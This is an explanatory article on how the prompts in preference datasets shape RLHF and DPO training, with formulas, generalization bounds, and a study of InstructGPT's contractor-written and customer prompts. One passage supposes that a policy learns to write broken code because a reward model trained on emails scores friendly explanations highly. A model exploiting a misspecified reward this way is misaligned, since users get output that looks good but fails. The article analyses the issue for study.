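# Prompt diversity in preference data for language models: how the tasks people write shape what models learn

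## Where prompts enter preference training

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. A model with no further training tends to continue the user's text even when the user wants an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and facts about calendars. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

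Post-training turns a pretrained model like Llama into an assistant like Tülu. Lambert divides it into three parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good responses. In preference training, it learns from choices between responses, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The newest part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

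All of this training uses prompts, the text a model has to respond to, such as a question, an instruction or a whole conversation so far. Models now write most of the responses that other models imitate, but Lambert lists writing prompts as one of the main jobs that people still do. Lambert adds that the prompts determine which topics the model trains on.

### One prompt's path through training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe for preference training. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Under this recipe, a prompt such as "Rewrite this email to be friendlier", followed by a curt message to a colleague about a late report, can be used several times.

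Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts with a contractor, whom the developer pays to write prompts or to write or judge responses. If the prompt is a request to make an email friendlier, the contractor writes the friendlier email, and this response is called a demonstration. SFT then adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the demonstration more probable, given the prompt and the words before it.

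Next the fine-tuned model answers the same prompt twice. It picks each word partly at random, so the two emails differ. One adds a greeting and thanks and keeps the deadline. The other is warmer but leaves out the deadline. A contractor reads both and picks the one with the deadline. The prompt, the two responses and the contractor's choice make up a preference pair.

The pair goes to a reward model, a second language model that developers alter so that it puts out a single number, a score, for a prompt and a response. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes small, as

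$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred response, *y_l* the rejected one, *D* the dataset and *r* the score. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying it to the difference between the two responses' scores gives the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers *y_w*.

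Suppose the reward model initially ranks the two emails in the wrong order, scoring the one with the deadline 0.7 and the one without it 1.2. The gap is −0.5, the estimated chance is 0.38 and the loss on this pair is 0.97. An update raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the gap reaches +2, the estimated chance is 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13, so the pair has little effect on later updates.

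Last comes the policy, which is the language model under tuning. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers feed it prompts, the email prompt perhaps among them, and it writes a fresh response to each. No person reads these responses. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. The aim, in a slightly rearranged form of the formula in Rafailov and colleagues, is to maximize

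$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where π_θ is the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of responses on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

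The symbol 𝔼 in both formulas means an average over the prompts in a dataset, so each kind of request counts in proportion to its share of the prompts. Requests for a rewrite made up 6.6 percent of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data. In a dataset with that mix, they would contribute about a fifteenth of the average.

A prompt with more comparisons does not have to carry more weight in training, either. If a contractor ranks nine responses to the email prompt, the ranking yields 36 pairs, all about one email. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss by the number of pairs so that each prompt still counted once.

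The two averages can be taken over different prompts. Tuning the policy requires no human labels, so at that stage a developer can add prompts whose responses no contractor has judged. The reward model then has to score responses to prompts unlike those it trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. Its loss is again an average over preference pairs, so a prompt can influence the policy only if the dataset includes two responses to it and a choice between them.

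### Prompts, responses and judges

"Diverse preference data" can mean several things. A formula from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, an audit of seven preference datasets, helps to keep them apart. With *c* for the choice between two responses, it reads

$$\Pr(x, y_1, y_2, c) \;=\; \Pr(x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(c \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The vertical bar means "given". Pr(*x*) is the prompt distribution, which describes which prompts occur in the dataset and how often. Requests for a friendlier email, for example, might be one in ten prompts, one in ten thousand, or absent. The middle term is the response distribution, which depends on which models generate the responses and how developers sample from them. The final term is the label distribution, which depends on who judges the responses and what instructions they receive.

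Each term can be broad while the others are narrow. A developer could collect a million different prompts but answer each with two nearly identical responses from one model. If both versions of every email are equally warm, people's choices between them cannot show how much warmth they like. Movva and colleagues make the same point about values. If both responses are always secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot be used to measure a preference between the two.

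Movva and colleagues also compared two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose makers both asked participants to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 language models. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was instructed to write four responses at a time with diverse values. PRISM's pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed in substance, such as whether a response brought up environmental issues. Movva and colleagues think this difference probably comes from how the responses were sampled. The comparison can't confirm that, because different people wrote the prompts, but giving prompt writers the same instruction clearly did not lead to similar data.

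Variety among the judges is separate from variety among the prompts. If a hundred contractors from twenty countries all judged the same fifty prompts about writing emails, their choices would reflect a wide range of tastes, but the data would include no examples of repairing code.

Dataset makers have often not said which kind of diversity they mean. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse or less biased than others. Diversity referred to the content of individual items in 58 of them, to where the items came from in 26, to topic areas in 18, and to the people the data represent in 16. It referred to the backgrounds of the annotators, the people who label the data, in only two.

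The review covers publications up to September 2022 and few if any preference datasets, so its counts do not carry over to RLHF, but the vagueness about what "diversity" means probably does. According to *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), it is still not always clear which definition of diversity a paper uses. Zhao and colleagues also found curators treating size as if it were diversity. For example, ten thousand prompts that each ask for a friendlier email make a large dataset with little diversity.

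### Diversity, coverage and representativeness

Even for prompts alone, diversity needs to be distinguished from coverage and representativeness. *Diversity* is how much the prompts in a dataset differ from one another. *Coverage* is the share of users' future requests that are of a kind the dataset contains. *Representativeness* is how closely the mix of tasks in the dataset matches the mix in use. Diversity depends only on the dataset, whereas the other two also depend on what users will ask.

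Statisticians have long distinguished coverage from representativeness. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) call a sample with coverage a Noah's Ark, because it holds at least one member of every relevant part of the population. A representative sample in the narrower sense is a miniature of the population, with every part in proportion. They found that 66 of the 108 papers that introduced datasets in one track of a major machine-learning conference in 2021 appealed to coverage, and 15 to the miniature.

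For example, suppose half of users' requests are to make emails friendlier, 30 percent are to fix code and 20 percent are factual questions. A contractor told only to vary the prompts writes six: a haiku, a chess problem, a riddle, a recipe, a crossword clue and a translation from Latin. The dataset is diverse, but it has neither coverage nor representativeness because it contains nothing that these users ask for.

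The table compares this dataset's prompt diversity with that of two others, using entropy as the measure. Entropy is higher when a dataset has more kinds of prompts and its prompts are spread more evenly across them.

| Dataset | Diversity (entropy, in bits) | Coverage (share of users' requests of a kind in the dataset) | Share of email rewrites (50% in use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six prompts | 2.58 | 0% | 0% |
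| The six, plus one email, one code repair and one factual question | 3.17 | 100% | 11% |
| Five emails, three code repairs and two factual questions | 1.49 | 100% | 50% |

Three well-chosen additions raise coverage from zero to complete but increase diversity only modestly. Matching the users' shares exactly then reduces diversity by more than half. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring coverage with entropy, which can work if the categories come from the population of interest. Here the categories come from the dataset, so entropy can be high even when coverage is zero.

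Coverage also depends on how finely one divides prompts into kinds. If all writing is one kind, a request for a haiku already covers requests for emails. If a friendlier email to a colleague and a friendlier email to a landlord are different kinds, hardly any dataset covers much. No division is correct in itself, but the useful one would group two prompts together when training on either improves the model's response to the other. Finding out which prompts help each other in this way takes experiments.

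A sample that matches the population's proportions is not always the better target. A developer may care a great deal about a request that only one user in a hundred thousand makes, such as a request from somebody in danger, and a proportional sample of ten thousand prompts would most likely contain no such case. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that people who build a sample for coverage usually depart from the population's proportions on purpose.

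### Where the prompts come from

Prompts reach a dataset by four main routes, and Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used all four.

- Contractors invent them, as expert workers did for the 9,500 prompts of a dataset with the name No Robots.
- User logs supply requests that people have made of a working system, and WildChat is a large public collection of such conversations.
- Existing datasets provide ready-made tasks; FLAN v2, for example, compiles classic exercises from language-processing research.
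- Models write prompts too: for Tülu 3, GPT-4o received short descriptions of imaginary people, about 250,000 in all, and produced mathematics problems, coding problems and instructions to suit them.

Only the user logs reflect how often people actually ask for each kind of task, and they cover one product's users at one time. With the other sources, someone has to decide which tasks to include. A developer who asks contractors for varied tasks is assuming that the request will bring in the kinds of task users will care about, and that training on more kinds of task will change the result. Testing the second assumption requires a way to tell whether a wider range of prompts changes what the tuned model does.

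## Theory: why behaviour on missing tasks is left to generalization

The objective that RLHF maximizes has an exact solution, and that solution depends on each prompt separately. Suppose, unrealistically, that a policy could set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best such policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

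The formula multiplies the frozen copy's probability of giving a response by a factor that grows with the response's score. It then divides by Z(*x*), the sum of these products over all possible responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the frozen copy answers the request for a friendlier email in one of two ways, keeping the deadline 30 percent of the time and dropping it 70 percent of the time. The reward model scores the version with the deadline two points higher. With β = 1, that version gets a weight of 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and the other gets 0.7, so the best policy keeps the deadline 76 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy is smaller, and the best policy keeps the deadline 96 percent of the time.

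Every number in this calculation belongs to the email prompt. To see why that is always so, take the part of the objective that concerns one prompt, the expected score minus the penalty. Some algebra turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy does not affect the first term, so the expression is largest when the divergence in the second term is zero. This happens only when the policy equals π* on that prompt. The objective is an average of such expressions, so an unrestricted policy maximizes it by optimizing each prompt's expression separately.

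A prompt's share of the dataset therefore doesn't affect how the best policy responds to it. Whether rewrites are half of all prompts or one in ten thousand, the best policy would still keep the deadline 76 percent of the time. But if the dataset contains no coding prompts, the average has no term for code. Two policies that behave identically on the training prompts then get the same value, even if one writes working programs and the other writes nonsense.

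Preference data compare responses to the same prompt, such as one email with another or one program with another, so they do not put responses to different prompts on a common scale. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes neither the choices the model predicts nor the best policy.

### What connects one prompt to another

Real policies are restricted because a neural network computes its responses to all prompts with the same parameters. An update that makes the email with the deadline more probable also slightly changes how the model writes a letter to a landlord or a Python function. This may help, if the model more reliably keeps every detail of a request, or hurt, if it starts to put friendly greetings into code. Shares matter again here because when prompts push the same parameters in different directions, the more common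 prompts push more often.

The reward model is a second way for the judged tasks to affect behaviour on missing ones. If a developer adds coding prompts only at the reinforcement-learning stage, a reward model trained on comparisons of emails will still score each program. If it has learned to reward warmth and completeness, it may score a broken program with a friendly explanation higher than a terse one that works. The policy then learns to write the broken program, because training favours outputs with higher scores. This does not happen in DPO, which has no separate reward model and trains only on judged pairs.

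Both connections depend on the network, its pretraining and how developers train it. The model's behaviour on a missing task is left to generalization in the sense that the preference data alone do not determine it.

The KL penalty holds the policy close to the frozen copy only on average over training prompts, so it does not ensure that the two stay close on missing tasks. Suppose the policy has a divergence of 0.1 from the frozen copy on every email prompt and 50 on every coding prompt. With no coding prompts in training, the average is 0.1, and the large change on code is not penalized. With coding at 0.5 percent of the prompts, the average rises to 0.35, and at 12 percent it is 6.1. DPO compares the policy with the frozen copy only on the two responses in each pair, so it does not penalize changes on missing tasks either. A tuned model may well stay close to the frozen copy on code anyway,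 because it started as the same network.

### How far error can grow

How bad could the result be? Sort prompts into kinds, and let *p* be a kind's share of the training prompts, *q* its share of use, and *e* the fraction of prompts of that kind to which the model responds badly. Then

$$\underbrace{\sum_k q_k e_k}_{\text{error in use}}=\sum_k p_k\,\frac{q_k}{p_k}\,e_k\;\le\;\Big(\max_k \frac{q_k}{p_k}\Big)\underbrace{\sum_k p_k e_k}_{\text{training error}}$$

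Error in use is at most the training error times the largest ratio of use share to training share. Suppose coding makes up 0.5 percent of training prompts and 12 percent of use, a ratio of 24. A model that fails on every coding prompt and no others has a training error of 0.5 percent and an error in use of 12 percent, the maximum the bound allows. A model with the same training error spread evenly over the other prompts has an error in use of 0.44 percent, so we can't tell the two models apart by their average error on the training prompts.

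When a kind is missing from training altogether, its ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, who study classifiers that choose between two labels, handle this case with a separate term. They apply the ratio only where the training data and the cases in use overlap. For the rest they assume the worst error that any of their models could make, because they see hardly any way to estimate it without further assumptions. In the simpler setting above, that gives

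$$\text{error in use}\;\le\;B\times\text{training error}\;+\;m$$

where *B* is the largest ratio among kinds that do occur in training and *m* is the share of use that belongs to missing kinds. If *m* is 3 percent, a model with no training error at all could still fail on 3 percent of requests.

Like coverage, *m* depends on how finely one sorts prompts into kinds. Coarser kinds make *m* smaller, but they require assuming that the model does as well on new prompts of a kind as on the training ones. The bound also assumes that only the prompts change between training and use, a situation statisticians call covariate shift. If contractors like long emails and users like short ones, the model can fail on requests that the dataset covers perfectly.

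A developer who knows how common each kind of prompt is in use can correct for some of the mismatch by weighting the prompts in the dataset. Each coding prompt would count 24 times and every other prompt 0.88 times. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work on this method assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that their exact values are known. Large weights cause problems even when they are known, because a few prompts have to represent many. In a dataset of 10,000 prompts, the 50 coding prompts would have to stand in for 1,200, and the usual formula gives the weighted dataset an effective sample size of only about 2,700. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of prompts that are missing from the dataset.

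An older bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Germain and colleagues restate, does not need the training data to overlap with use. It adds two quantities to the training error. One is the combined error of the single model that does best on training and use together, which nobody can measure without judged examples from use. The other depends on how differently two models of the same type can behave. If the type includes two models that agree on everything except code, they never disagree on a training set without code but disagree on 12 percent of use, so the bound grows by at least 12 percentage points. The bound is tighter only for types of model whose behaviour on emails constrains their behaviour on code.

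These bounds describe the worst case, so they neither guarantee nor rule out good performance on a missing task. For example, a model pretrained on a great deal of code may handle coding requests well after preference training on emails alone.

### Estimating how much is missing

The quantity *m* concerns requests that nobody has collected, but it can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a random sample by the size of the sample. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953.

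Suppose a developer draws 10,000 requests at random from a product's logs, sorts them into kinds and finds 300 kinds with only one request each. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 3 percent of future requests (300/10,000) will be of kinds absent from the sample. If the developer set aside one of the 10,000 requests at random, there would be a 3 percent chance that the other 9,999 included none of its kind. The request set aside can be treated as one that arrived after the others, so the next new request should be of an unseen kind about as often.

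This reasoning holds only if the next request comes from the same source as the sample. Tasks that contractors invent do not meet that condition, and the contractors' instructions can push the estimate to either extreme. Suppose contractors write 1,000 prompts and are told never to repeat a kind of task. Every kind occurs once, so the estimated missing share is 100 percent, even if those kinds include everything that users ask for. If they instead write five versions each of 200 tasks, no kind occurs only once, so the estimate is zero, even if none of the tasks involves code. Both estimates are about what the contractors would write next, which may differ greatly from what users will ask. Removing duplicates from logs before counting causes a similar problem, because it makes common kinds look rare.

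A developer with a contractor-written dataset can still estimate what it lacks by comparing it with a random sample of real requests. If 120 of 1,000 sampled requests have no counterpart in the dataset, it lacks counterparts for about 12 percent of real requests, give or take two points.

### Many prompts or many responses

Prompts, responses and judgements all cost money, so a developer with a limited budget has to choose between collecting more prompts and collecting more responses to each. A statistician can treat the resulting data as a two-stage sample, with *N* prompts drawn first and then *M* responses to each.

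Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, work out the consequences for a different purpose, measuring how far apart two language models are. They need an average over prompts and responses, and the variance of their estimate, meaning its expected squared error from chance, is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{NM}$$

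The same formula applies to other averages, such as the average quality of a model's responses. V_between measures how much quality varies from prompt to prompt, and V_within measures how much it varies among responses to the same prompt. Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term, so with 100 prompts the first term stays at V_between/100 even if each prompt has a million responses.

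If only responses cost money and the budget allows *T* of them, then *N* = *T*/*M* and the variance becomes (*M* × V_between + V_within)/*T*. This is smallest at *M* = 1. Oyama and colleagues conclude that it is best to collect one response to each of as many prompts as possible if further prompts are free.

Prompts from paid contractors are not free. Survey statisticians face the same problem when a team has to reach an area before it can interview any households there. A guide from the UN Statistics Division gives a cost model with a fixed cost, a cost for each area and a cost for each household. Leaving out the fixed cost, let a prompt cost *a* and a response *b*. A budget *C* then pays for *N* = *C*/(*a* + *bM*) prompts, and the variance is

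$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{C}\Big(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{M}\Big)(a+bM)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *M*. One, V_between × *bM*, grows with *M*, and the other, V_within × *a*/*M*, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$M^*=\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

Suppose a prompt costs nine times as much as a response, and the variance among responses to one prompt (V_within = 4) is four times the variance among the prompts' averages (V_between = 1). Then *M*\* is √(9 × 4) = 6. With a budget that would buy 1,500 responses, the choices compare as follows.

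| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 21 | 50 | 0.024 |

Giving up a third of the prompts halves the variance, but going on to 50 prompts makes it worse again.

The calculation applies to estimating an average, which is not the same as tuning a model well. Preference training needs at least two responses to a prompt, so *M* = 1 isn't possible. The formula also ignores what a model learns from one prompt about others, though Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, did find in one experiment with a fixed number of annotations that four responses per prompt worked well and 128 badly. Finally, the formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. If the contractors writing the prompts never write about code, a thousand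 more of their prompts will make the average more precise, but it will still be an average over the wrong mix of tasks.

### Prompts that teach little

Some prompts contribute almost nothing to preference training, however many judgements a developer collects, because people are evenly split between the responses. Suppose people compare two emails, and only the second includes a deadline. If they are evenly split, half the judgements raise the first email's probability and half lower it, so the updates mostly cancel. If 88 people in 100 prefer the email with the deadline, the updates add up in its favour.

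Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, turn this idea into a measure called preference variance, or PVar. For each pair of responses that the model writes to a prompt, they compute the probability that the first beats the second. PVar is the variance of that probability across pairs. It is zero when all the responses are equally good and can't exceed 0.25. Their example of a prompt with low PVar is "Are you an AI assistant?", which a model answers in much the same way every time. A question about how to hack a computer has high PVar, because responses range from refusals to harmful instructions.

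Their main theorem concerns the gradient, the direction and size of the change that a prompt asks for in the model's parameters. For DPO they give the limit

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\|\;\le\;C(x,\theta)\cdot \mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

where *C* depends on the model and the length of the responses. If PVar falls from 0.125 to 0.001, the limit falls to a fifth. This is only an upper limit, so a prompt with high PVar need not produce a large update.

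The theorem also conflicts with what happens at the first step of training. It computes PVar from the preferences implied by the policy's differences from the frozen copy. At the first step the two are identical, so PVar is zero for every prompt and the limit would forbid any learning, yet DPO does learn from people's choices. The argument works there if PVar is instead computed from the preferences of the people who judge the responses. Guo and colleagues do something close to this in practice, sampling five responses to a prompt and scoring them with a separate reward model.

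They then tested whether PVar is a good way to choose prompts. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on the half of a dataset with the highest PVar, a random half and the half with the lowest. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, the win rate was 36.2 percent for the highest-PVar half, 34.9 for the random half and 34.8 for the lowest. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the rates were 36.2, 33.6 and 32.9 percent, in the same order.

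Training on only the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest PVar, with the dataset's original preference labels, gave a win rate of 34.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the full dataset and 24.8 percent for the untuned model. So a developer can discard most of a dataset's prompts and do slightly better on a general benchmark. But the gains are modest and not uniform. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, with the largest of three reward models, the top and bottom halves of prompts by PVar gave win rates of 35.1 and 35.0 percent after the length correction.

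The experiments did not test whether the selected prompts still covered rare kinds of task. They may not have, because PVar depends on what the model can already do. If a model writes only broken programs in some unusual programming language, people may find them all equally bad, and selection by PVar would then drop the prompts on which the model most needs help.

Adding such prompts to the dataset may not be enough either, because the responses matter too. In theoretical work on DPO, "coverage" usually means whether the data include good responses to a given prompt, not whether they include the right prompts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a high-quality response unchanged if that response never occurs in the comparisons. This is too strict for a real network, where parameters are shared and training on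 one response shifts the probabilities of others, but the missing response still gets no direct training signal. If both programs in a pair are broken, a contractor's choice can teach the model which is less broken, but it does not directly raise the probability of a working program.

Pan and colleagues also varied response quality while keeping the same UltraFeedback prompts. When the rejected response was always the worst available, replacing low-quality preferred responses with the best ones raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. When the preferred response was always the best available, changing the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6 and 36.5 percent.

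## The tasks OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT

Early RLHF research on language models mostly dealt with one task at a time. To train a model to summarize Reddit posts, for example, researchers needed Reddit posts, which were easy to find. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would follow almost any written instruction, so they needed prompts as varied as users' requests. Their paper is the first documented case of paying contractors to invent varied tasks for preference training, though the models it describes are now many generations old.

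### Why OpenAI could not start with users' prompts

OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, through an API that let customers send text to the model and get text back. It therefore had plenty of customer prompts, but few were instructions. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so customers wrote openings that would lead to the result they wanted. Someone looking for a boy's name might type the heading "Baby name ideas for a boy" and two names, and let GPT-3 extend the list. With a model that follows instructions, the same person could ask for ten names.

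GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it instead wrote three more requests for stories, none of them about a frog.

OpenAI needed instructions to train a model to follow them, but customers would not send many until such a model existed. Contractors therefore wrote the first prompts, along with demonstrations. OpenAI used these for SFT and gave API customers the resulting model in January 2021, according to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the model's successors. Customers then sent instructions to this model through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and these became the main source of prompts for later versions. A recurring notice told customers that OpenAI could train on what they typed there. OpenAI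 left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

The contractors' tasks may have had a lasting influence through this first model. People tend to return to a tool for what it does well, so a model tuned on those tasks probably attracted more requests like them. It is unknown how strong this effect was.

### Plain, few-shot and user-based prompts

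OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them mainly for their judgement. Applicants had to flag sensitive text and rank responses much as the researchers did, and write good responses to sensitive prompts. None of the selection criteria involved inventing tasks.

The contractors wrote three kinds of prompt. For *plain* prompts, Ouyang and colleagues write that OpenAI asked the contractors to "come up with an arbitrary task, while ensuring the tasks had sufficient diversity". It is unclear from this wording whether the contractors or the researchers were responsible for ensuring diversity. Ouyang and colleagues also don't define a measure of diversity or say how much would be sufficient.

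A plain prompt can be about anything, but contractors could only write about what occurred to them. None of them were programmers, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), a write-up of a talk by Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author. They were therefore unlikely to think of many requests to repair code, however hard they tried to vary their tasks. *Self-Instruct* (2022), which proposes having a language model write instructions instead, describes human-written instruction data in general as often limited in quantity, diversity and creativity.

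A *few-shot* prompt contains worked examples of the task. Contractors wrote an instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", and several pairs of a query and a response, in this case a tweet and the word "Positive" or "Negative". OpenAI then built each prompt from the instruction, some of the completed pairs and one further tweet for the model to label. This format works best for tasks with many small, similar cases, such as labelling, extracting or converting text. Contractors could also have used it for stories, but they would have had to write several complete stories for a single instruction.

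For *user-based* prompts, OpenAI started with applications to its API waitlist, in which people had described what they wanted to use the API for. One contractor read a list of applications and turned them into vague, high-level tasks, leaving out anything specific to an applicant. Other contractors then wrote prompts for those tasks. For instance, if a chain of dental clinics had applied for help answering patients' emails, the contractors writing prompts might have seen only "replying to customers".

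This method could bring in uses the contractors would not have thought of, but only those that applicants had foreseen and described. Anonymizing the descriptions also removed the details that distinguish one request from another. The applicants were not representative of future users, because the waitlist had begun with OpenAI employees and was skewed towards their networks.

In some of the published examples, contractors asked the model to turn a recipe into a shopping list, use the word "serendipity" in a sentence, answer three questions about a news report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death, and explain why anxiety can feel like a lump in the chest. The researchers picked the examples to show a range of tasks, so they are probably more varied than a random sample.

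### How the contractors' share fell

Contractors wrote most of the prompts only for the first stage of training. The counts below are for the training sets.

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

Summaries of the project tend to obscure the fact that contractors wrote most of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI's announcement describes the demonstrations as responses to prompts that customers had submitted, but this was true of only 11 percent of them. The conference version of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues refers to "a small number" of contractor-written prompts, which is accurate for the later stages but not for SFT.

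The number 11,295 also overstates how many different tasks the contractors invented, because OpenAI built many of the prompts from the same few-shot instructions. Suppose a contractor writes one instruction for classifying the sentiment of a tweet and labels five tweets. OpenAI can make five prompts by asking the model to label each tweet in turn, with the other four as examples. If each prompt includes only two of the other four, there are six ways to choose them for each tweet, so the same material yields 30 prompts for one task. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many distinct instructions the contractors wrote. If the average instruction produced ten prompts, the contractors would have written about 1,100 instructions.

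The prompt lengths support the same conclusion. The table gives the lengths of SFT prompts and their demonstrations in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Contractors wrote the demonstrations in both rows.

| Source of the prompt | Prompt, median (mean) | Demonstration, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 324 (437) | 18 (38) |
| Customers | 67 (153) | 39 (88) |

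The typical contractor-written prompt was nearly five times as long as a customer's, but its demonstration was less than half as long as the one for a customer's prompt. Few-shot prompts would produce this pattern, since they contain many examples and need only a short label in response. Some other tasks would too, such as the shopping-list prompt, which contains a full recipe and has a single line of ingredients as its demonstration.

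SFT trains the model on the words of the demonstrations, so longer demonstrations contribute more to training. Customers supplied 11 percent of the SFT prompts, but responses to those prompts made up 22 percent of the demonstration text, estimated by multiplying the number of demonstrations by their mean length. Most of the text still came from responses to contractors' tasks.

Although OpenAI had selected its contractors for their ability to handle sensitive text, they seem to have written sensitive requests far less often than customers did. Contractors labelled 6.9 percent of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, but only 0.9 percent of the SFT prompts, nine-tenths of which contractors had written. The labels don't cover every prompt, and repeated few-shot instructions could distort the percentages, but these problems probably don't fully explain a sevenfold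 difference.

### What OpenAI did with customers' prompts

Before training on the Playground prompts, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another one. If a customer pasted a thousand articles after the same long instruction, this rule would prevent them from filling the data with near-copies of one task. But it misses requests for the same thing in different words, and it can discard different tasks if a customer pastes the same article first and then asks for a summary one time and a headline the next.

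OpenAI also limited how many prompts any one source could contribute. The paper's main text puts the limit at 200 per user ID, but the appendix puts it at roughly 200 per organization. The difference matters for large customers, because an organization with fifty users could contribute 10,000 prompts under the per-user limit. Either limit deliberately makes the dataset less representative of the Playground's traffic to leave room for more customers' tasks.

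The reward model's training set had an average of 5.35 prompts per customer, which implies that its customer prompts came from about 5,000 customers, compared with about 40 contractors. These customers had real uses in mind. For most of the project, however, they came through the same waitlist as the applications used to write the user-based prompts.

OpenAI removed personal information from the training prompts and split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set. A random split would have put near-identical requests from the same customer in both sets and made the model look better than it was. Splitting by customer means the test better reflects how the model performs for new customers, but only those using the Playground.

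Contractors sorted the customers' prompts into ten kinds, which several later datasets reused. These are each kind's share of the reward-model data, with examples based on those of Ouyang and colleagues.

| Kind of task | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
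| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science-fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Sum up a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Respond to an unclear fragment |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | State the moral of a story in the prompt |
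| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

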